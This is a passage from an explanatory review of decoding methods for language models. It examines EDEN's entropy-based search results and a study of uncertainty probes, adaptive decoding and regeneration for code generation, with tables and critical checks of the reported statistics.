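| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
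| MATH-500 | 27.4% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| HumanEval | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
| SciBench (university science) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

Beam search used 1,200 expansions (continuations explored) on every benchmark, so EDEN got similar or better results with less search. On HumanEval, however, EDEN solved only about four more problems than beam search, and the 95% intervals extend about seven percentage points on either side of each score. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and Granite 3.3 2B, scored 19% with both methods and 18% with greedy decoding.

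The formula also implies that EDEN rarely branches. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so ln V is 11.8. A second branch requires an entropy of 4.7 nats if the software rounds down, or 3.5 nats if it rounds to the nearest whole number. An even split among 30 tokens has an entropy of 3.4 nats and wouldn't add a branch under either rule. The method can still explore many continuations because each new branch stays active until a more probable one replaces it or the search rules it out. If the software follows the published formula, EDEN's results provide little evidence about steps with 0.7 to 2 nats of entropy, where many drift points lie.

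Evans and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, searching more at high-entropy steps finds higher-probability continuations than spreading the same amount of search evenly across steps. One assumption is that the gap between the best token and its rivals narrows as entropy rises. The earlier examples with many unlikely alternatives show that this doesn't hold at every step. The proof also covers only the probability of a continuation, not its correctness. In a test on 50 MATH-500 problems, adding scores from an external judge raised EDEN's accuracy from 32% to 36%, a gain of two problems.

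### Regenerating whole programs

Rakasi and colleagues compared three responses to uncertainty in models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Two of the responses rely on a probe of the model's internal activations that estimates how much several sampled programs would differ in behaviour.

Adaptive decoding runs the probe on the model before it writes any code. If uncertainty is high, it switches from greedy decoding to a decoder with learned entropy thresholds, modelled on AdaDec. Uncertainty-based regeneration runs the probe on the finished program, then samples new programs until one has low enough uncertainty or it reaches five attempts. The third response also regenerates programs up to five times, but stops when one passes all the tests.

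The table gives the change in the number of problems solved, calculated from the published percentages. There were 31 HumanEval problems and 155 from BigCodeBench:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy pass@1 | Adaptive decoding | Regeneration by uncertainty | Regeneration by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | +1 | −3 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | −1 | −1 | +2 |
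| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | −2 | −1 | +8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 27% | −4 | −5 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 30% | −7 | −6 | +12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 18% | +1 | +9 | +31 |

Adaptive decoding lowered pass@1 in four of the six cases, and uncertainty-based regeneration lowered it in five. The paper's abstract gives the same counts, but its main text reports a drop in "five of six HumanEval configurations" for adaptive decoding, although the table has only three HumanEval configurations. The abstract that Rakasi and colleagues published on the conference website gives 10 of 12 and 11 of 12. The tables are the most reliable source because their percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems. On HumanEval, for example, every change is a multiple of 3.23 points, or one problem in 31.

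The researchers conclude that weak uncertainty signals are harmful when they trigger corrections on their own. But over all 558 attempts, adaptive decoding solved 12 fewer problems, and uncertainty-based regeneration solved seven fewer, a total that includes a gain of nine for one model. These small losses are better evidence that the methods didn't help than that they did harm.

These results also don't directly contradict He and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved five more of 164 problems with AdaDec on HumanEval+ and two fewer of 31 here, a difference that chance could easily produce. The implementations probably also differ, since adaptive decoding took 2.8 times as long as greedy decoding for this model on HumanEval, compared with 1.6 times for AdaDec.

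Regeneration can lower pass@1 even when the warning is informative. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct and a probe flags 40, of which 16 are correct. The warning is informative because 40% of flagged programs are correct, compared with 73% of the others. But the flagged problems are also harder, so new samples might be correct only 35% of the time. Replacing all 40 programs would then leave 14 correct instead of 16. To improve pass@1, the system has to identify which flagged programs to keep.

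The system uses tests to decide which programs to retry. Because it keeps every program that passes and retries only the failures, it can't lower its score on the same tests, so the gains in all six cases are partly built into the method. The score also allows up to five attempts, while a normal pass@1 allows one. The study's P(True) score has a similar advantage because it also relies on tests. Neither result shows what a user without tests could achieve.

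Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty scores, which take little compute, to decide when to run tests that take more. This could save time if testing is slow, but wrong programs with low uncertainty would go untested. They didn't measure whether this would catch more errors than testing the same number of programs at random.
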